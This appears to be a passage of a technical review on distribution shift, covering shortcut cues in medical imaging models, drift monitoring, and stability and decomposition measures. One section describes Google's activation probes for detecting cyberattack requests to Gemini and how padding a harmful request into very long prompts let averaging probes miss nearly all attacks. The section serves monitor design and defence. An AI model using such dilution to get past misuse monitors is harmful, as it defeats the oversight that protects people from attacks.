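If the development error is 5% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of development data and 30% of new inputs, the error on new inputs is at most 33%, plus the allowance. Mishra and Liu tighten the limit by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing with the model on new inputs that resemble the old ones. The guarantee assumes that the labelling rule has not changed and that the model disagrees with the true labels no more than it disagrees with the critic.

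Newer estimators have not removed the need for such assumptions. *ALSA* (2025) reports that every earlier method it tested was wrong by more than 10 points on at least one dataset. Its own method, which uses the raw scores a model gives to each class, stayed within that margin. But no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can be right for every shift, because two shifts can contain the same inputs with different correct labels, and the method will give the same estimate for both.

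## Observations of systems in use

When a model goes into use, its inputs can shift in ways nobody chose, because of a new hospital, a new scanner or a new kind of user. The resulting drops in performance matter most in practice, but they are the hardest to interpret because researchers know less about what changed than they do when they edit questions or rebuild a test set. Most studies that identify a cause do so by running an experiment as well as observing the drop.

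### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

An early example is a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify hospitals. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

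The table gives the AUC (also called AUROC) of convolutional networks trained on images from Mount Sinai, NIH or both. AUC measures how well a network ranks images with pneumonia above images without it. Each network was tested on images not used to train it.

| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
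| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower on NIH images than on Mount Sinai images. But even the network trained at NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH images, about 0.05 below the Mount Sinai network's score on Mount Sinai images. The NIH network scored only 0.055 lower on Mount Sinai images than on NIH images, but 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network did on Mount Sinai images. Comparing networks on the same images controls for the difficulty of the images, though the networks also differed in the amount and labelling of their training data.

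The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 on the pooled images to 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled figure is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Knowing the hospital helps to rank two patients only if they come from different hospitals. About 91% of the pooled pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A ranking that ignores the X-rays and puts every Mount Sinai image first therefore has an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a ranking on the test images.

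The network did no worse in Indiana than within the individual hospitals it had trained on. Its score dropped because the pooled score had overstated its ability to read X-rays, and splitting the development data by hospital was enough to show this.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and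 their pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for the emergency department. Training a model on images from one hospital therefore does not remove this kind of cue.

The cue was therefore available. To test whether networks use it, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

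| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the network did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. As the hospital became more informative, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is much better evidence of reliance on the hospital than the original drop, because the researchers changed how well the hospital predicted the disease while keeping the sources the same. The rise in the pooled score is clear, but the fall in the Indiana score is less certain, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap (0.645–0.819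 and 0.552–0.730).

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice by combining 408 positive images, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. For comparison, they built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, one positive and one negative.

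DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either dataset scored almost perfectly on held-out images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance in the first case and 60% in the second.

DeGrave and colleagues tested rival explanations. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. Concept shift was a more serious possibility, because images chosen for publication probably show visible signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. When the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained. The Spanish images could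 still be harder to classify, since the signs in them may be fainter than those in published figures. The high scores of networks trained on the Spanish images do not rule this out, because those networks could also have learned to recognise the source.

To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, but the network had changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this result alone cannot show which change mattered.

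When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative chest X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one in two. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%. Swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size seldom had as large an effect (p = 0.005 and p = 0.001). In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5. These results show that the network responded to markers and position, but because they come from individual images, they don't show how much of its accuracy depended on those features.

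Testing a model at another hospital can fail to reveal that it relies on a cue both hospitals share. Networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher on both datasets. If either feature is correlated with COVID-19 in both, a classifier can use it without performing worse on the second. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a network's ability to detect sex does not show that the COVID-19 classifiers used it. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube might do well on past images from every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

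### Pathology models and the hospital signature

These networks are now old, and developers of medical AI often start from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data. In pathology, such a model turns an image of stained tissue into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train small classifiers on the embeddings. Hospitals differ in how they prepare, stain and scan tissue. If a model had learned to ignore these differences, its embeddings would contain little information about which hospital an image came from.

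De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found that embeddings from ten public pathology models predicted the hospital an image came from more accurately than the tissue or type of cancer. When a classifier built on these embeddings made a mistake, it tended to confuse an image with images of another class from the same hospital. A larger benchmark, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 models it tested.

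Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, also studied 20 pathology models, using images of lymph nodes with and without tumours. They classified each image by a vote among the images with the most similar embeddings. This method identified tumours with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 93–99%, and the hospital each image came from with 91–100%. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs identified the hospital with 91.2%, slightly lower than any of the pathology models. Pretraining on tissue images therefore did not cause any of the 20 models to discard the information that identifies the hospital.

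A model can encode the hospital without giving it much influence. To measure which factor dominates, Grisi and colleagues compare two distances for each image. One, d_bio, is the average distance to the five nearest images that have the same diagnosis but come from another hospital. The other, d_hosp, is the average distance to the five nearest that come from the same hospital but have another diagnosis. The margin is

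(d_hosp − d_bio)/(d_hosp + d_bio)

A margin is positive when a model places images with the same diagnosis closer together than images from the same hospital. The best models had a median margin of 0.20, which means that images with a different diagnosis were about 1.5 times as far away as images with the same diagnosis. The worst model, Hibou-L, had a median of −0.44, which means that they were only about 0.4 times as far away. Thirteen of the 20 models had positive medians, but even Virchow2, one of the two best, had a zero or negative margin for 12.9% of images.

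To test whether the margin predicts how classifiers behave, Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on each model's embeddings while making hospital and diagnosis increasingly correlated in the training set, much as Zech and colleagues had done. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations across three benchmarks of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals represented in training and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The weaker relation at new hospitals is unsurprising, since they differ in other ways besides lacking the artificial correlation. The experiment also cannot show which part of the signature is responsible, because each hospital label combines differences in staining, scanner and tissue preparation.

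Further training can weaken the hospital's signature in a model's embeddings. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every tested model's robustness index by between 0.048 and 0.366. The index runs from 0 to 1 and is based on whether an image's close neighbours share its diagnosis or its hospital. Class separation in the embeddings changed comparatively little. Much of the models' dependence on the hospital was therefore avoidable.

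### A large change in inputs without a loss

A hospital that installs a model can immediately measure whether its images differ from earlier ones, because the measurement needs no labels. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested whether such a measurement predicts a loss of accuracy. The model, PathGen-CLIP, compares a tissue image with two written descriptions, one of tumour and one of normal tissue, and chooses the closer match. They used images from the five hospitals in Camelyon17 and kept the model unchanged. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different type.

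Researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and measured how far the embeddings had moved, relative to ordinary variation within the reference hospitals.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two measures of distance between distributions | about 25 times normal | about 25 times normal |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlated features | about 130 times normal | about 270 times normal |
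| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every method detected a large shift at both hospitals, but the model's performance dropped at only one, where the shift was smaller by one measure. A different tumour rate cannot explain this, because half of the images in each batch showed tumours. A distance between two sets of inputs includes every change in appearance, even changes that don't affect the model's decision.

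Guan and Zhou also propose monitoring the model's confidence, which they measure as the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of tumour the model gives for each image. This is 0 when every answer is an even guess and 1 when every answer is certain. Confidence fell where accuracy fell and rose where accuracy held. The 20 batches make each measurement precise, but there are only two new hospitals, and a useless indicator would rank two hospitals correctly half the time. Confidence can also stay high when a model follows a cue, as when DeGrave and colleagues' network gave million-to-one odds that depended heavily on a side marker.

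The study does not identify a narrow assumption either. The model may depend on colours that the Hamamatsu scanner renders differently, or tumours may be harder to recognise in that hospital's images. The study has no edit or retrained model to compare, so the drop in performance fits both explanations.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

In some systems, the narrow assumption is visible in the design. Google DeepMind uses activation probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of internal activations for each one. A probe computes a score from these vectors, and the system can intervene if the score passes a threshold. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe takes far less computation than having another language model check each prompt.

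Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe what happened when probes trained on short prompts met very long ones. The simplest probe gives each token's activations xⱼ a score using fixed weights w, and averages over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ wᵀxⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 on average, and harmless tokens score −1. The request alone averages 5. In an otherwise harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is (100 × 5 − 899,900)/900,000, or about −0.999, while an entirely harmless prompt averages −1. No practical threshold can separate the two. Averaging works only if the request makes up a large part of the prompt, as it did in the short training prompts but may not in use.

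An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights during training. This helps less in long prompts. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, 100 harmful tokens have 94% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in a prompt of 900,000. Training on short prompts does not push the probe to learn a more extreme weighting.

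The repair follows from the diagnosis. Kramár and colleagues calculate a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest:

score = maxₜ [Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ], with each sum over the ten tokens ending at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can no longer dilute a harmful passage. The table gives error rates for this probe, which the researchers chose for further study, and for some alternatives.

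| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest single token, applied to a trained attention probe | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |

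The long attacks used different requests from the short ones, so the rise from 13.69% to 99.13% could partly reflect harder requests. Comparing probes on the long prompts alone avoids this problem. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34%, so the activations still contained the information that the original probes failed to detect. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, and the selected probe came close to this result without it.

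The last row of the table shows the opposite risk. A maximum over more tokens is more likely to be high by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Averaging over a window smooths out some isolated high scores, which may explain why the selected probe raised far fewer false alarms.

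Devbunova had to build a crossed design to find out that the evaluation-awareness probe followed layout. The averaging probe's formula already implies how the probe will fail, and the experiment confirms the size of the failure.

### Validation on a different distribution

Developers usually choose a model's settings using a validation set from the same distribution as the test set, so the test score does not measure how well those settings work on data from another distribution.

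Kramár and colleagues deliberately used different distributions for training, validation and testing. Their ordinary harmless training prompts included traffic from one Google product, while validation and test traffic came from another. The validation set contained no coding prompts, and the test set contained only coding prompts. Harmless questions about security appeared in training and testing but not in validation, and long prompts appeared only in testing. No prompt appeared in more than one set.

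The researchers used the validation set to choose the threshold and the random seed. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. To choose the seed, they trained each design 100 times and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. Because the test data differed from the validation data, making these choices on the wrong distribution contributed to the reported errors.

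Choosing the best seed on validation data reduced the weighted test error by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical seed, and the seed that did best on the test was often much better than the chosen one. D'Amour and colleagues' account of underspecification would predict this. Changing the probe's design reduced the error more, from 0.064 for a typical plain-average probe to 0.025 for a typical probe of the best design.

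A validation set without long prompts could not have revealed a problem with them, however much it differed from the training data. A validation set that differs from the training data makes the reported scores less flattering, but it reveals a new weakness only if it happens to include the relevant change. The test set also becomes less independent once researchers design probes to fix a failure they know about. The selected probe's 3.03% is good evidence that it handles long prompts, but weaker evidence of how it would handle an unforeseen shift.

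The researchers also constructed the long prompts rather than taking them from live traffic. They surrounded requests with code from public repositories, usually to a length of more than 900,000 tokens. Real users may write other kinds of long prompts, and a probe's error rates on those could differ. The findings informed the probes Google deployed, but the published error rates come from these constructed tests.

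### Simultaneous changes and missing labels

Outside such tests, several things usually change at once. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sources used. A difference in accuracy between these hospitals could therefore come from sicker patients, different equipment or concept shift. Methods such as that of Cai and colleagues can divide a drop in accuracy among some of these causes, but they require labels from the new site.

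A model's performance can drop even between groups of patients at the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The collection periods overlapped, but the second ran almost a year longer, and the patients, the virus and its treatment could all have changed in that time. To investigate the drop, the researchers retrained the model in several ways and redrew the training set 200 times to see how the AUC varied with the choice of patients.

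There are often too few labels to measure a drop in performance precisely. If a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases, testing it on Indiana's 39 cases gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 384 cases. At a pneumonia rate of 1%, someone would have to label about 38,000 X-rays to find that many. Guan and Zhou note that correct labels are often unavailable after a model goes into use. When labels come from later tests or the course of the disease, the inputs may have changed again by the time the labels arrive.

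The labels available for a misuse monitor can also be one-sided. If reviewers read only the prompts that a probe flags, they will find its false alarms but never its misses. If the probe misses 99% of attacks in long prompts, they will see only that it flags few prompts. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged prompts would correct this in principle, but if one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one.

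## Measuring how small a shift does harm, and which part of it

A hospital with no labelled scans from a new site cannot measure its model's accuracy there, but it can use its development data to calculate how far the mix of cases would have to change before the model's error passed an acceptable limit. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one way to evaluate a model without test data from the new distribution. Once the hospital has labelled cases from the new site, it can use a different calculation to divide any drop in accuracy among its possible causes.

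### The smallest harmful shift

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) defines a model's stability as the size of the smallest distribution shift that raises its expected loss to a chosen limit. A developer can set this limit in familiar terms, such as an error rate of 20%, which is easier than guessing how large a future shift will be.

The size of a shift is its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a development distribution P and a shifted distribution Q,

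KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q(z)/P(z))]

The logarithm measures how strongly a case z favours Q over P as its source, and the divergence is the average of this logarithm over cases from Q. It is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical. If the divergence is 0.14 nats, 33 cases from Q provide about 4.6 nats of evidence on average, which corresponds to odds of 100 to 1 that they came from Q.

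With R for the loss on a case, stability is

I = min KL(Q‖P) over all Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y

This looks like a search through every possible distribution, but a classical result by Donsker and Varadhan turns it into a search for one number, λ:

I = max over λ of {λy − log E_P[exp(λR)]}

The best λ also describes the most harmful shift of that size. This shift multiplies each case's frequency by a factor proportional to exp(λR), so cases with higher R become more common. To estimate stability, Namkoong and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the development cases and find λ numerically.

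Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of development cases and the limit is 20%. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The maximum occurs where exp(λ) = 4.75, or λ ≈ 1.56, so

I ≈ 1.56 × 0.20 − log(0.95 + 0.05 × 4.75) ≈ 0.14 nats

The corresponding shift makes the model's errors four times as common and its correct cases about 16% rarer. The same number, 0.14, also limits how often chance could produce such an error rate. Among m cases drawn at random from the development distribution, the probability that the model gets at least 20% wrong is at most exp(−0.14m), which is less than one in a million for 100 cases.

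Estimation is harder when individual losses can be very large, because a few extreme cases then dominate the average of exp(λR). Normally, four times as much data halves the error of an estimate. For a class of losses with long tails, Namkoong and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this rate once the limit y exceeds a certain threshold. At twice that threshold, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

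### Why the error rate can settle the answer

When answers are simply right or wrong and any shift is allowed, stability adds nothing to the development error e. A shift that brings the error rate to y can change three things: the share of errors, the mix of cases among the errors, and the mix among the correct answers. Its divergence is the sum of three corresponding parts:

KL(Q‖P) = {y log(y/e) + (1 − y) log[(1 − y)/(1 − e)]} + y KL(errors) + (1 − y) KL(correct)

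The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero when a shift leaves both mixes unchanged. The smallest harmful shift therefore has a divergence equal to the part in braces, which contains only y and e. Two models with 5% error have the same stability even if one makes mistakes at random and the other makes them whenever a metal token misleads it.

The measure can even give the wrong model a higher score. In the earlier example, model A followed a cue and had 5% development error, while model B used the real feature and had 10%. With an error limit of 20%, A's stability is 0.14 nats and B's is 0.04. A appears about three times as stable, even though it was the model that lost 35 points when the cue moved.

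When the loss is graded, two systems with the same average loss can still differ in how often they do very badly. Namkoong and colleagues compared rules for deciding which job a server should handle next. A neural network trained on a simulator had a slightly lower average cost than a classical rule (1,869 against 1,904), but slightly lower stability against a cost of 3,721 (0.225 against 0.236). The classical rule was also more robust in simulations with changed arrival and service rates. This fits the idea that the network had adapted too closely to the steady rates in its simulator.

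### Letting only chosen variables shift

To test whether a model relies on something in particular, an investigator can restrict what is allowed to change. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into a mutable set W, an immutable set Z and the rest, V. They factor the distribution as

P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) P(W | Z) P(Z)

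and let only P(W | Z) change. Their example is a diagnostic model whose predictions may depend on whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. To study a change in doctors' habits, W is the test order and Z is the patient information that doctors use to decide on it. When the researchers instead let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution, so it no longer isolated the doctors' habits.

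Subbaswamy and colleagues fix the size of the shift and calculate the loss, the reverse of a stability calculation. For a chosen proportion of the data, they find the subsample of that size with the highest expected loss. They select cases only by W and Z, and the distribution of Z must stay the same as in the full data.

Suppose that, for models A and B, the label is immutable and the cue is mutable. The cue contradicts the label in 5% of the development data, and A's worst quarter of the data contains all of these cases, so A's error there is 5/25, or 20%. B's error stays at 10% however the cue shifts, because its mistakes are unrelated to the cue. Under the same restriction, A's stability is 0.14 nats and B's is infinite, since no change in the cue could bring B's error to 20%. The restricted measure ranks the models correctly, but only because the investigator already suspected the right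 cue.

Namkoong and colleagues tried a restricted version on the US National Health Interview Survey. They trained three models on data from 2015 to predict, from 396 variables, whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the previous two weeks. They then let the distribution of only ten variables shift, including education, working hours and the number of home visits by health professionals. For each of the three models, a second model estimated the error rate at each combination of these ten variables. These estimates can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a single prediction is either right or wrong, so the overall error rate no longer determines how small a shift does harm.

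The table uses the researchers' limit of 44.1% error, roughly three times the models' test error. The "any shift" column applies the formula in braces to the test errors, and the last column gives their estimates.

| Model | Test error | Stability, any shift | Stability, ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
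| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

LightGBM is narrowly the best model by test error and by unrestricted stability, but the worst when only the ten variables can shift. In the surveys up to 2018, its accuracy fell substantially while the other two models held steady. Namkoong and colleagues found that the number of home visits had shifted a lot and that LightGBM relied on it too heavily. All three models were tested on the same people, so the fact that some people may be hard for any model to predict cannot explain why only LightGBM got worse.

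The evidence for the measure itself is weaker. It ranked LightGBM last of three models, but a random ranking would do that one time in three. The random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, yet it held up about as well as logistic regression. The estimates also depend on the second model. If that model smooths over a small group for which the predictions are poor, the stability estimate will be too high.

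Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) had already proposed a closely related measure for statistical estimates in *The s-value*. They look for the smallest shift, measured by KL divergence, that brings a parameter, such as the slope of a regression line, to zero. The s-value is exp(−KL), so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical regression lines, each with a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, but their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second dataset follows a curve, so the slope of a line fitted to it depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Changing only the distribution of the inputs can therefore bring the slope to zero, again with an s-value of 0.63. In the first dataset, changing only the input distribution cannot bring the slope to zero.

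### Cases that the development data lack

All these measures only change how often existing cases occur. If Q contains cases that P could never produce, the KL divergence is infinite, so the search excludes them. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different events occur. The limitation is most serious when a cue predicts the label perfectly, as location did for the network that sorted stars from moons. If that network made no errors on the original kind of image, reweighting those images could not produce any, and the network's stability would be infinite.

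Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore let the inputs themselves change, at a price. In one version, replacing an original case ẑ with an altered case z and changing its weight from 1 to w costs

θ₁ w d(z, ẑ) + θ₂ (w log w − w + 1)

Here d is the squared distance between the two inputs, and the label must stay the same. θ₁ and θ₂ are the penalties for altering inputs and for reweighting them. If θ₁ is infinite, inputs cannot be altered, and the measure reduces to the stability measure of Namkoong and colleagues, apart from the factor θ₂.

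For right-or-wrong answers, the new ingredient is d\*, the squared distance from a case to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The lowest total cost of reaching an error rate r is

max over h ≥ 0 of {hr − θ₂ log E[exp((h − θ₁d\*)₊/θ₂)]}

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. A case that the model already gets wrong has a d\* of zero and counts in full. A case close to an error counts for almost as much, and a distant one for nothing.

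Two models with 5% error can now receive different scores. Suppose the first model is barely right on another 15% of cases. Altering those cases slightly raises its error to 20%, and the size of that shift is almost zero. If the second model's correct cases all lie far from any error, the smallest shift that raises its error to 20% is a reweighting of size 0.14θ₂.

The old label may not apply to the altered input, as with edited test items. The result also depends on how distance is measured. Moving a small token on an X-ray changes few pixels, while a new scanner may change all of them slightly, and neither distance measures how likely the change is in practice.

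### Splitting a known drop into three parts

With labelled data from the new distribution, an investigator no longer needs to imagine a worst case. Recht and colleagues group every difference between their old and new images into one distribution gap. Cai and colleagues divide such a gap into parts with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

Its central problem is that concept shift can only be measured on inputs that occur in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new input densities, Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S with density

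s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/[p(x) + q(x)]

This is high only where both densities are high. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and R_Q(x) its expected loss under the new one. The rise in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

- **Harder familiar inputs:** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- **Concept shift:** E_S[R_Q − R_P]
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

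Suppose a pneumonia model moves to a new hospital, and take age group as the only relevant feature of the inputs.

| Patients | Share at old hospital | Error at old hospital | Share at new hospital | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 2% | 0% | – |
| Middle-aged | 50% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| Elderly | 0% | – | 50% | 30% |

The overall error rises by 15 points, from 5% at the old hospital to 20% at the new one. Only middle-aged patients occur at both hospitals, so they make up the whole shared distribution. Moving from all of the old hospital's patients to only its middle-aged ones raises the error from 5% to 8%, so 3 points come from familiar inputs that are harder. Switching to the new hospital's labels raises it to 10%, so 2 points come from concept shift. Including the elderly patients raises it to 20%, so the remaining 10 points come from unfamiliar inputs.

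Real inputs rarely fall into such neat groups, so Cai and colleagues estimate π(x), the probability that an input is new, by training a classifier on equal numbers of old and new inputs, or by adjusting for unequal numbers. They weight each old case by π(x) and each new case by 1 − π(x), then compare the weighted average losses. In the example, π is 0 for the young, 0.5 for the middle-aged and 1 for the elderly, so only the middle-aged have any weight.

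This weighting becomes unreliable if the classifier is almost always right. Zech and colleagues' network recognised the source hospital of more than 99.9% of X-rays. With such a classifier, a few ambiguous scans would carry most of the weight and the estimates would be very noisy. For images, Cai and colleagues therefore use features computed by a model instead of the pixels.

### What each part implies about the model

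A large concept-shift term doesn't necessarily count against the model. If the new hospital uses a stricter criterion for pneumonia, even a model that applied the old criterion perfectly would lose accuracy. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) tests whether a changed population or covariate shift explains a scoring model's decline, and attributes the rest to intrinsic model degradation. That name is misleading if borrowers with the same recorded details have become more likely to default, because the model itself hasn't changed.

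Concept shift can also come from a variable missing from the data. Cai and colleagues deliberately left out education when they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and tested it in Maryland. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and they used DISDE to attribute a substantial part of the loss to concept shift. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so the same recorded characteristics went with different chances of having a job. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The first model had in effect been fitted to West Virginia's levels of education, but its inputs contained no sign that this would matter.

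Describing the inputs differently can also move the whole loss from one term to another, even though the model and its mistakes stay the same. Model A's 35-point drop, for example, is covariate shift if the analysis uses the full inputs and concept shift if it uses only the cue. With the full inputs, cases in which the cue contradicts the real feature make up 5% of the old data, 40% of the new data and about 10.8% of the shared distribution. DISDE therefore assigns 5.8 points to harder familiar inputs and 29.2 to unfamiliar ones. With only the cue, it assigns all 35 points to concept shift, provided the cue is as common as before.

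The covariate terms also leave the cause of the error ambiguous. The model's 30% error on elderly patients might arise because it relies on a pattern found in younger lungs, or because pneumonia is harder to see in the elderly. DISDE uses the losses of only one model, so it cannot show how well another model would do on the same scans.

A model trained on the new data can help here. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, use a measure called relative regret:

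relative regret = (error of the old model on new data)/(lowest error of any comparable model on new data) − 1

Suppose a model trained at the new hospital errs on 8% of the middle-aged and 12% of the elderly, or 10% overall. The old model's relative regret is then 20/10 − 1, or 100%. Ten of the 15 points were avoidable, and the other five arose because the new patients are harder even for a model trained on them. Relative regret removes the effect of difficulty but still includes concept shift, so it works best alongside a decomposition.

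Cai and colleagues' study of age shows why the distinction matters when fixing a model. They trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom are easy to classify because they are still in school. The model was 66% accurate on the general population, and DISDE attributed most of the loss in accuracy to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%, so at least seven points of the loss came from the narrow training set. When the training data had too many young people rather than only young people, more of the loss came from inputs that were familiar but harder to classify. Reweighting the existing data was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

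Reducing one part of a performance drop can enlarge another. A method called DANN trains a network to compute features that look alike in old and new data. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images and found that it reduced the part of the drop caused by shifted features. But the relation between those features and the labels became less stable, and the network did no better on new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

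### Locating the affected groups and features

A model's average performance can hide a large drop for one group of people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop that matter. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group that seems to have had a larger drop than this, and the rest to test whether the drop is real. It tests separately for covariate shift and concept shift. If either test finds a drop, SHIFT checks whether a change in just a few variables could account for it.

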